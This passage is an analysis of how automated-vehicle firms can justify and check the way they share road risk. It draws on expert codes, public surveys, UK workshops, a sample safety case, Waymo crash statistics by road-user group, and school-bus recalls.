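| Crossing it to pass a parked van | Wait behind the van | Oncoming road users, the person unloading | May pass if the stopped car is itself a hazard and the view is long |
| Mounting a kerb for an ambulance | Pull over as far as the lane allows | People on the pavement | May pass at walking pace if the pavement is clearly empty |
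| Rolling through a stop sign | Stop | Anyone the car has not detected | Fails, because it saves only time |

These conditions are stricter than the experts' guidelines because they never let a car break a rule for comfort or punctuality. Some passengers will spend several minutes behind a cyclist for no benefit they can see. If that happens often, lawmakers can change the rule for everybody. Britain's Highway Code already lets drivers cross a solid white line, if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or a cyclist doing 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. The simulated cyclist was doing 5 km/h, so a car in Britain could lawfully have overtaken once the road was clear. Firms could use their logs to show road authorities where a line causes long waits and how risky it would be to cross, but the car should wait until an authority acts.

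## Justifying the chosen values to the people affected

An automated car behind a cyclist can wait, which delays its passenger, or pass closely, which endangers the cyclist. Either person can reasonably ask why the firm chose its rule, and the firm needs a better answer than that an engineer set the weights for delay and risk. Designers can appeal to expert codes, surveys, public workshops, the owner's choice or the way people already drive. Each can support part of a justification, but none can determine the weights by itself.

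### Expert codes

In 2019 the European Commission appointed fourteen independent experts to advise it on the ethics of driverless vehicles. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), contains 20 recommendations on road safety, data and responsibility. Santoni de Sio (2021), the group's rapporteur, lists its members in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* as four philosophers, four transport engineers, two lawyers, two psychologists, a data scientist and a social scientist. They spoke for themselves, not for the Commission or their employers. No one had elected them or appointed them to represent road users such as cyclists, so the authority of their recommendations depends on the reasons they gave.

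Two recommendations address how risk is shared. Under Recommendation 1, no category of road user should be at greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. A firm may not offset an increase in risk with less congestion or pollution. It also may not average risk across its fleet, because each new model and software update has to pass separately. Recommendation 5 concerns existing inequalities. If cyclists' share of deaths is larger than their share of time on the road, cars may have to slow down near them or give them more space. Other people may then get less space, provided that the total harm to them does not rise. The group regards the extra room as correcting an inequality that human drivers partly cause, and denies that it values cyclists' lives more highly.

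In the country road example, under the invented figures used earlier, always taking the close line puts the cyclist at more risk than human drivers do, and always taking the wide line does the same to the car passenger. Recommendation 1 therefore rules out both. A fleet complies if it takes the wide line on about a third to three quarters of its passes.

| Risk per 100,000 passes | Cyclist | Car passenger | Lorry driver | Total |
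|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Fleet, wide line on a third of passes | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Fleet, wide line on three quarters of passes | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 3.1 |

Recommendation 5 favours the last row if cyclists currently suffer the most harm relative to their time on the road. But that row has a slightly higher total risk, and the group gives no figure for how much extra risk greater equality is worth, so the designer still has to choose how to weigh the two.

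The measure of exposure also matters, and the group suggests using hours spent on the road. A pedestrian covers about 5 kilometres in an hour and a car perhaps 50, so if both face the same risk per hour, the pedestrian's risk per kilometre is ten times as high.

A second code, *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), comes from a committee of researchers and industry experts. The committee accepts that no technology can maximise everybody's rights at once and leaves policymakers to decide which rights come first. Policymakers have mostly left that decision to designers, so this gives designers little guidance. The committee's advice on handover times is more useful. Experts don't agree on how many seconds a driver needs to take back control, so the committee sets no figure and asks each company to document and justify its own. A firm could also document and justify the weight it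 gives to a cyclist's safety. Poszler has since written that the field has yet to work out how to turn high-level values into software.

### Surveys

Surveys can reach people whom expert groups don't consult. The largest is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed a car that would cause deaths whether it stayed on course or swerved, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many people were in danger, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes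 people's choices, averaged over all the others.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users spared younger characters about three times in four, 49 percentage points more often than older ones. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which differed in the strength of these preferences. People in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had a weaker preference for the young and a stronger one for pedestrians who obeyed the law. A cluster of mostly Latin American and French-influenced countries favoured women, the young and the fit more strongly than the others did. A firm that followed local opinion would have to program its cars to make different choices in Tokyo and Bogotá.

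The survey was large but not representative, because its respondents chose to visit the site. Some countries had barely a hundred respondents. The preference for the young conflicts with Germany's ban on distinguishing people by age. Awad and colleagues don't conclude that governments should follow the public's preferences, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices children.

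#### The dispute about equal treatment

Users of the Moral Machine could not say that age or sex should be irrelevant. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions, and gave about half of them the extra option of treating both groups equally. Among people without that option, 87.7% chose to save women over men. Among those who had it, 97.9% chose to treat women and men equally, and about 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally.

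The Moral Machine team, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that only the first two options mentioned killing. The third option's policy would sound much worse if it were described as "indiscriminately" killing children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a second study in which the third option also mentioned killing. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender. 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who were obeying the law over those who were breaking it.

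The reply also included unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set sliders to show how much each factor should matter. A slider in the middle meant indifference, which users expressed most often about sex and fitness. They also favoured equal treatment regardless of social status, although their earlier choices had favoured high-status people. They still leaned towards saving the young. However, each slider started at a position estimated from that user's forced choices, which may have influenced its final position.

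Both teams' data therefore support ignoring sex, fitness and status, but conflict on age. Even where people agree that cars should be impartial, a car needs some other rule to choose between two people, such as saving the larger group or choosing at random. Bigman and Gray suggest that cars can value lives equally by ignoring age or failing to detect it, but this is too simple for ordinary driving, because a car that treats a child as a small, distant adult may detect the child too late.

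None of these surveys helps set a passing gap, because a person's view of who should die in a certain crash doesn't show how long they would wait to give a cyclist another half metre. Geisslinger's survey for the Munich planner was closer to the designer's task, since it produced weights, but it was small and unrepresentative.

#### Approving of one car and buying another

People also answer differently when asked what is moral than when asked what they would buy. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of between 182 and 451 Americans each. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a relative and rated their likelihood of buying a car on a 100-point scale. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them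 both and 50 for one that protected its passengers.

This is a social dilemma because each buyer gains from a car that puts its passengers first, while people agree that everyone would be better off if no one had such a car. A law could require cars to be impartial, but participants opposed such a law, and their median likelihood of buying fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it. The researchers worry that the law could delay safer cars and cause more deaths than it prevented.

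That would be a serious objection if the figures predicted sales, but participants were imagining their own certain death, whereas a fair planner mostly makes its passenger wait a few seconds. They also answered in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in such a car, and the researchers caution that opinion may change. The results give a firm a reason to study its customers, but they don't make it fair to put passengers first.

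### Whether a preference makes a rule right

A firm that argues its values are right because most people want them must also assume that these people are entitled to decide the matter. Bigman and Gray point out that if the Moral Machine experiment had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the results might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would think this justified programming that bias into cars.

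A majority may also be voting on a risk it doesn't bear. Suppose one adult in twenty cycles and everyone answers a poll in their own interest. Letting cars pass cyclists more closely would win by 95% to 5%, but the result would show only that few people cycle. The social dilemma also shows that one person can hold conflicting preferences. A designer who relies on what people would buy and ignores what they think is moral is making a value judgement.

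Preferences still matter. Awad and colleagues argue that even a solution that all ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. Surveys can reveal objections that a firm has overlooked and help to choose between rules that are all lawful and leave nobody worse off. On the country road, a survey that properly represented cyclists could help to set the fleet's share of wide passes somewhere between a third and three quarters, but it could not justify a share outside that range.

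### The British workshops

Participants in a deliberative workshop get information and time to discuss it before they give their views, whereas surveys usually record what people think before anyone has explained the question. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops on whether automated vehicles should match "careful and competent" human drivers. The department published the report, dated March 2026, on 17 June on its page *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026).

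Eighty-four people took part, in separate groups of drivers and non-drivers. Leicester and Stirling each had 15 drivers and 14 non-drivers, and 15 drivers and 11 non-drivers came from in and around Acle, a village in Norfolk. They discussed their local roads, questioned an expert, and sorted driving scenarios and types of safety evidence.

Before the workshops, 37.9% of respondents considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark, and afterwards 72.6% did. The organisers had used a graph to explain that the phrase meant a much higher standard than average driving, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have raised support. The increase therefore shows that people accept the standard as the organisers described it, but they might not accept a different standard that a regulator later applied under the same name. The researchers also say that the sample does not represent the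 country.

The disagreements are more useful to a designer. Most drivers thought that the majority of British drivers were already careful and competent. None of the Leicester non-drivers thought so, and they described feeling unsafe near their homes. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted automated vehicles to go more slowly than human drivers and raised concerns about driving too close to cyclists. Rural drivers did not want vehicles so cautious that they frustrated everyone else. This is the conflict between safety and delay, and the people who would be at risk are on the opposite side from those who would be delayed. The workshops tested a benchmark, though, and participants were not asked to settle that conflict, so a firm cannot cite the workshops to support a particular gap or waiting time.

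A firm could hold workshops that ask participants to choose between two settings. It could show them the risk and delay that each setting creates for each person, and record their reasons as well as their votes. Recruitment would need care. The organisers of the British workshops struggled to find rural non-drivers, partly because the journey to the venue in Norwich put them off, so the people with the fewest ways of getting around were the hardest to include. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) argues for wide participation because transport innovation may otherwise serve only a few groups' needs. Participants cannot consent on behalf of cyclists who weren't there, but a good workshop can show whether the firm can defend its reasons when other cyclists question them.

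### Letting the owner choose

In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", which would let a car's user choose a setting from altruism to egoism, with impartiality in the middle. The user, rather than the manufacturer, would then make the moral choice.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa supply the best argument for such a control. They warn that when technology bypasses individual decisions, designers and others may end up making personal choices that they have no right or particular competence to make. This is persuasive for choices about the passenger's own comfort, route or risk, but how closely to pass a cyclist is not the passenger's personal choice. Even if the designer has no right to choose the cyclist's risk, it doesn't follow that the owner does.

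Generous settings affect other people too. An altruistic owner who always chose the wide line would lower the cyclist's risk but triple the lorry driver's. The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that owners who are free to choose will protect themselves, partly because they expect others to do so, and that this makes everyone less safe. They favour one mandatory setting. In the EU, a selfish setting would also conflict with the rule that fully automated vehicles must not put their occupants' lives above other people's.

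Letting owners choose a driving style is easier to defend if the firm first sets limits that protect everyone outside the car. Within those limits, an owner could choose, for example, a style that brakes more gently by slowing down earlier. A style that changes lanes more often would need the same justification as the default, because it affects the same drivers.

Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks an algorithm is to blame for the harm it does. A buyer who understood the options surely bears some of the blame. But the firm wrote every option and decided to sell it, so the firm remains responsible too.

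### Human driving as a benchmark

Human drivers' safety record is a good minimum standard for automated vehicles, since people can fairly object to software that makes them less safe than they were, but it is a poor target. Suppose that human drivers seriously injure six cyclists per million hours of cycling and one car occupant per million hours of car travel. An automated fleet that halved both rates would make both groups safer, but cyclists would still face six times the risk that car occupants do. Bonnefon and colleagues, in the EU group's report, would want that ratio to fall.

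Human driving also affects who uses the road. If a road is so frightening that no child cycles on it, no child cyclists are injured there. An automated fleet that matches human drivers on that road will also injure no child cyclists, but it will help to keep children from cycling there. Human drivers already frighten the non-drivers in Leicester, who would not be reassured to hear that automated cars will drive as well as humans do.

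Somebody also has to choose which human drivers to compare automated vehicles with. The trade body techUK argues that no single measure suits every vehicle, and that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be largely ineffective until automated vehicles are widespread. It wants manufacturers to define and demonstrate the safety level for each deployment. techUK is right that early data will be limited, but a firm that picks its own benchmark can pick one that makes its vehicles look good. Participants in the British workshops objected to companies "marking their own homework" for much the same reason.

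### Writing a fairness claim into a safety case

A firm can bring these sources together in its safety case, which UN Regulation No. 185 will require. In an example with invented figures, a taxi firm in rural Germany wants to justify how its cars overtake cyclists. Its software, release 8.2, makes a car wait until it can leave the cyclist at least 2 metres and no oncoming vehicle is near.

| | Human drivers | Release 8.2 |
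|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk per 100,000 overtakes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk to people in the overtaking car | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Risk to oncoming drivers | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average wait before overtaking | 6 seconds | 14 seconds |

The entry in the safety case might read as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On two-lane rural roads in the service area, release 8.2 overtakes cyclists without raising any group's risk above the level with human drivers. It cuts cyclists' risk by at least as large a share as car occupants' risk. |
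| Argument | Nobody should be less safe because the firm runs taxis. Cyclists gain nothing from being overtaken, so they should get at least an equal share of the improvement. The cost is a short delay to people in vehicles. |
| Evidence | 20,000 recorded encounters rerun in simulation, 600 track tests with a dummy cyclist, 45,000 gaps logged on the road, and two workshops with cyclists, other non-drivers and drivers |
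| Known weaknesses | Simulated cyclists do not react to the car. Only 310 of the recorded cyclists were children. The figures for human drivers come from dry weather. |
| Condition for withdrawal | More than 1 in 1,000 overtakes in any month leave less than 2 metres, or any group's estimated risk exceeds the human figure. The cars then stop overtaking cyclists. |
| Person responsible | The head of planner safety, by name, who can stop overtaking across the fleet without anyone else's approval |

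The claim is specific enough that evidence could disprove it, unlike "Our cars treat all road users fairly", which is compatible with almost any evidence. The claim also names one release because, under the EU group's first recommendation, a good result for release 8.2 does not carry over to 8.3. The firm must rerun the tests before making the same claim about 8.3.

Writing out the argument lets people dispute a particular premise. A driver stuck behind the taxi may object to the extra eight seconds. If each taxi carries one passenger and has one driver behind it, 100,000 overtakes delay those people by about 444 hours in total. If a harm of 1 stands for a serious injury, the rule prevents 2.3 serious injuries, with about 190 hours of delay for each. By the American road appraisal figures, preventing one serious injury would justify about 65,000 hours of delay, even if the injury were only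 a tenth as bad as a death. The firm therefore has a good answer to the driver, though it wouldn't if the wait were several hundred times longer.

Each piece of evidence supports only part of the claim. The simulations are relevant to the risk estimates, the logged gaps show whether the cars keep their distance, and the workshops test whether people accept the reasons for the delay. The expert code supports the premise that no group should be worse off. The Moral Machine would not support any part of the claim, because its users were not asked about overtaking.

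The most worrying weakness is that the data include only 310 children. Detectors miss children more often than adults, and a good average for cyclists could hide a bad result for children. The firm should collect more data or limit the claim. It could, for instance, stop its cars from overtaking cyclists near schools when children are travelling.

A firm should set the condition for withdrawal before launch, when it has less to lose from a strict one. The condition also has to trigger a specific action. If Waymo had suspended freeway trips after its second closed-lane incident in autumn 2026, it would have protected road workers sooner.

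Naming a person as responsible is fair only if that person has real power. Bonnefon and colleagues, in the EU group's report, want everyone involved to know their obligations and be able to explain what the vehicle did. They warn against both scapegoating and impunity. A head of planner safety who could not read the logs or stop the cars would be another moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent. The tracing condition for meaningful human control also requires that the person understand how the planner behaves.

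### What outsiders need to see

Cyclists cannot check any of this themselves, so the firm should publish the whole entry, including the weaknesses, along with the risk and delay for each group, the source of the human figures and a record of every withdrawal. An independent assessor also needs the weights, the recorded scenes and a way to run the planner on new scenes. Lütge and colleagues suggest that each country could let a designated body examine the vehicle's code and data after a fatal crash.

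The British workshops support this division. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes. Participants tended to distrust information directly from manufacturers. Many also wanted the data to be open, even if they might not read all of it.

Firms have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as source code and training data, and videos of passers-by raise privacy problems. The EU group accepts that commercial interests deserve consideration and suggests that firms might sometimes share information extracted from their data instead of the data itself. But a firm that chooses its own summary can hide important details. For example, an average passing gap of 2.3 metres could include one pass in 200 at under a metre. Regulators should therefore specify what the summary must include,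 such as the share of passes closer than certain distances for each type of road user.

Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold those figures, because a competitor could measure the gaps with a sensor on a bicycle. Legal liability is probably a stronger motive. A written list of weaknesses could help an injured cyclist's lawyer, so a firm that discloses its weaknesses may face claims that a secretive firm avoids. Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by requiring the list from every firm, and courts could treat concealed weaknesses more severely than disclosed ones.

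## Checking on the road who carries the risk

The taxi firm in the safety case example claims that its cars put no group at greater risk than human drivers do. Simulations and track tests can support that claim before launch, but only injury data from real roads will show whether it was true. The firm should choose its groups, exposure measure, baseline and injury threshold before it looks at the crash records, because an analyst who chooses them afterwards can usually find a comparison that makes the cars look safe.

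### Four choices to make in advance

Pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, people in the automated car and people in other vehicles should at least be separate groups. Children need their own figures where the data allow, because detectors miss them more often. But testing many groups produces false alarms. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and the firm tests each group separately at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will show a "significant" difference by luck alone.

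The firm divides the number of injuries by an exposure measure. Injuries to cyclists per mile driven by the fleet measure how much danger each mile creates. Injuries per hour of cycling, the kind of measure the EU's expert group suggested, measure how dangerous cycling is. Trends in the two rates can differ. For example, if automated cars injure half as many cyclists per mile but people travel twice as many miles in them, cyclists are no safer.

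The usual baseline is the average human driver. Under the British draft principles, the baseline would instead be unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers in comparable places. A firm can also use its own previous software as a baseline. Suppose human drivers injure 10 cyclists per 100 million miles, one software release injures 4 and the next injures 8. The newer release is safer for cyclists than human drivers but twice as dangerous to them as the release it replaced.

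*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the threshold for a serious crash. Jang first counted a crash as serious if it caused a visible injury, set off an airbag or led to any vehicle being towed. By this definition, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. When Jang ignored tows of the automated vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained for driverless vehicles. Firms tow their own cars whenever the software cannot resume driving, even if the damage is slight.

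### A total that hides a loss

The figures below are invented and show injuries per 100 million miles.

| | Car occupants | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Fleet A | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Fleet B | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Fleet C | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Fleet A cuts total injuries by 78%, but it injures 20% more cyclists than human drivers do. A firm that published only the total would be hiding the increase in cyclist injuries.

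The British draft would have vehicles avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. On one reading, a group has a complaint only if its risk rises, so Fleet A fails while B and C pass. On a broader reading, a group also has a complaint if its risk falls much less than another group's. Fleet B also fails on this reading, because it cuts car occupants' risk by 89% and cyclists' by only 10%, while Fleet C still passes because it cuts both by 80%.

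The narrower reading fits the wording better, since a group whose risk has fallen has not suffered an increase. The Department for Transport also explains the principle by saying that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. But cyclists could object to Fleet B, where they make up 9 of the 19 people injured, compared with 10 of 100 before. Choosing Fleet C instead would spare seven cyclists and injure eight more car occupants. A firm should treat a rise in any group's risk as a failure, but an unequal gain only as something to explain, because some injuries are harder for a planner to prevent than others.

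### Waymo's results by type of road user

Waymo has published data on enough driverless miles to check the risk to some groups of road users separately. The British government cites reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists over 56.7 million miles, which come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). On 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) announced results for more than 270 million miles. The table uses the figures on Waymo's safety data page, which cover 271.3 million miles in five urban areas through June. The expected number is the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last column accounts for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but treats the human figures as exact.

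| Injury crashes | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| All types | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |

None of these groups is worse off than with human drivers. The ranges for pedestrians and cyclists overlap, so it isn't clear that cyclists gained less.

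Rear-end crashes clearly improved less than other types. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but would have been about a sixth with human drivers. This seems to be mostly because other drivers run into the automated cars. Across all operators, Jang found about 12 serious crashes in which a driverless vehicle rear-ended another vehicle for every 100 in which a driverless vehicle was rear-ended. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. A planner can prevent most crashes in which its own car hits another from behind. It has less control over being hit, though it can make the car easier to follow by braking early and gently.

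#### People in the other car

Waymo's figures do not separate injuries to its own passengers from injuries to people in other vehicles, because the federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash. Airbag data give some indication of how the risk is divided. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo fell by 95%, from 1.06 to 0.05 per million miles, while crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell from 1.61 to 0.29. The difference between these rates is the rate of crashes in which only another vehicle's airbag went off, which fell by 56%, from 0.55 to 0.24.

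Rear-end crashes probably account for much of the gap, because a car that runs into the back of a Waymo sets off its own front airbags. The gap therefore doesn't show that the planner favours its passengers. A regulator enforcing the EU's ban on putting occupants' lives first would still need this comparison, measured by injuries.

#### The method and its critics

Waymo gets its own crash data from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and the human figures from police records and mileage data for the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It counts every crash in which another party touched the car, regardless of fault, with exceptions such as when the Waymo was properly parked.

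The company's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an outside check in July 2026. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

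The two analyses agree closely on injuries, but their results for San Francisco look very different. IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes there, while Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes. They cover different crashes and periods, so both may be right. But a firm that could choose its threshold after seeing the results would report the 90% figure.

Correcting for unreported crashes makes little difference. Without the correction, human drivers would have had 44 injury crashes with cyclists instead of 65, and Waymo's 9 would still be 80% fewer. Empty cars matter more, because they have no passengers to injure. Jang found that nobody was on board in 52% of driverless crashes, and estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars make the safety gain for vehicle occupants look larger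 than it is, but not the gain for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car either way.

The comparison leaves out injuries to people who swerve away from a Waymo and fall without touching it, because police records of human drivers would normally leave them out too. This omission matters particularly to cyclists, because swerving and falling is a likely way for a close pass to hurt them. The published breakdown also has no separate figures for children, older people or wheelchair users. It excludes freeways, so it cannot show the danger to road workers in closed lanes.

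Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers. It says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. That is a real obstacle, but it means the results show an improvement on current traffic without showing whether the cars match the careful and competent driver that British law describes.

### Other operators

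No other American operator can be compared in this way, because companies must report their crashes but not their miles. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies from 2021 to 2024. Without mileage, a low count could mean that a company drove safely or that it drove very little.

Older data from San Francisco, where California collected more information, give a partial picture. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise had significantly more. Yet Cruise's rate of crashes involving vulnerable road users was not dramatically different from the human rate. A better or worse total crash rate therefore does not mean that the risk changed in the same way for every group.

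Crash rates are also a poor guide to rare disasters. In 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, then dragged her along the road. Regulators found that Cruise had not been open about the dragging, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024). Any comparison based on operators' own reports is reliable only if the operators report honestly.

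Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of the rate, using a language model to classify the firms' written reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19% to 56% as large. This method includes every operator, although Waymo accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison. It can't test fairness by itself, because a group's share can grow while its risk falls. In Fleet B, cyclists' share of injuries rises from 10% to 47% although fewer cyclists are hurt. Requiring every firm to publish its driverless miles would solve this problem at almost no cost.

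### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose human drivers injure one member of some group every 10 million miles. If a fleet is equally dangerous, the chance that it drives n miles without such an injury is:

chance = e^(−n / 10 million)

At 30 million miles this is e^(−3), or 5%. Driving that far without an injury is therefore enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is no worse than human drivers for this group. Each injury increases the distance needed.

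| Injuries so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 3 | 78 million |

A firm should plan for more than the minimum distance. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still have only a 22% chance of completing 30 million miles without an injury. The distances are also impractical for a small operator. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would need 16 years to cover 30 million miles.

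In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about one injury crash with a cyclist every 4.2 million miles, so Waymo needs at least 12.5 million miles to test its record for cyclists. It has driven 8.6 million in Atlanta. If the rate there matches the average for all its cities, even a record of no injuries to cyclists would not yet show that Atlanta's cyclists are no worse off than with human drivers. If one in ten injured cyclists is a child, testing the record for child cyclists takes 125 million miles without an injury to any of them. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

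Comparing software releases is harder still. The EU's expert group wanted each update to pass separately, whereas Waymo pools the data from all its releases because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. Its cars have about one injury crash with a cyclist every 30 million miles, or one every seven or eight weeks at four million miles a week. If an update doubled that rate, detecting the change with reasonable confidence would still take roughly a year, and by then the company would have replaced the software several times. Injury counts can therefore show whether a large fleet is safer than human drivers, but they accumulate too slowly to identify a bad update in time.

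### Signals that arrive before injuries

Data on passing distance accumulates much faster. Suppose human drivers leave cyclists less than a metre in one of every 200 passes. If a fleet completes 600 passes without a close one, the same arithmetic gives 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human rate. A large fleet could complete that many passes in days, for each release and each city. Sensors on bicycles could measure the rate for human drivers. Close passes are also worth counting because they frighten people even when nobody is hurt.

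Near misses need a definition, such as coming within one second of a collision at the current speeds. A vehicle heading towards a stationary pedestrian at 50 km/h would meet that definition at 14 metres. Many respondents to the British government's call for evidence wanted firms to report near misses, and a few wanted records of those involving vulnerable road users. Several industry respondents told the Department for Transport that near misses are neither useful nor practical for judging automated driving, and another pointed out that human drivers have no comparable records. Without human data, a firm can still compare near misses between its own releases, or between cyclists and pedestrians. But near misses are useful only if they predict injuries, so the firm should check that releases with more near misses also later injure more people.

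When Waymo still had test drivers, it used simulation to count the collisions that would probably have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports no event, real or simulated, in which a Waymo hit a pedestrian or cyclist. In one real and two simulated events, a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a stationary Waymo. A driverless fleet has nobody to take over, but its engineers could replay recordings of its cars passing cyclists, simulate the cyclist swerving half a metre, and count the collisions.

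Hard braking is easy to record, but it can have different causes. A car that brakes sharply for pedestrians may be detecting them late, or may be responding well to people who step out suddenly. The log also leaves out anyone the car never detected, so the firm should also have people check randomly chosen stretches of video for anyone the car missed.

In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) hit a girl near her school in Santa Monica after she got out of a car and crossed quickly between queuing vehicles. The car had braked, and she reported minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). We can learn almost nothing from one injury about whether the cars are careful enough around children. We could learn more from the speeds at which they pass school queues, and Waymo has presumably recorded thousands of such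 passes.

#### Differences between neighbourhoods

A fleet can also treat places differently. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, but much of this gap comes from differences in the human crash rate, which is 2.49 per million miles in the Los Angeles comparison and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates are much closer, at 0.86 and 0.67. A firm that compares a poor district with a rich one should publish both its own crash rate and the reduction, since a large reduction may only mean that the streets were already dangerous.

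Outsiders could make this comparison for Waymo, which publishes its mileage by small map areas and the postcodes of most of its crashes. Most neighbourhoods will have too few injuries to compare, so the comparison would have to rely mostly on passing gaps and near misses. Some British respondents also wanted to know whether firms serve deprived areas at all. If the taxis avoid a district, they cause no injuries there, but its residents also miss out on the safer driving.

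### How one error repeats across a fleet

Sometimes a single unusual event is the warning. In Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. A Waymo wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo, running the same software, made the same mistake and hit the same pickup. Waymo then updated its whole fleet within a few weeks and filed a recall, which in the United States is a formal notice of a safety defect. Because Waymo owns its cars, it could update them all without waiting for owners to visit a garage.

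Waymo's school bus recall involved far more incidents. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo drove round a bus in Georgia. The regulator had details of only one incident, but concluded that earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. It was right to treat one event as evidence about the whole fleet. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, one of them while a pupil was crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

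According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would drive on while the bus was still signalling. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused requests to suspend service in school districts and said its cars now performed better than human drivers in these situations.

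The violations continued, and by mid-January the Austin district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One, on 12 January, was the pass that followed a remote assistant's wrong answer, a mistake that updating the car's software alone could not prevent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that five human drivers passed the same bus.

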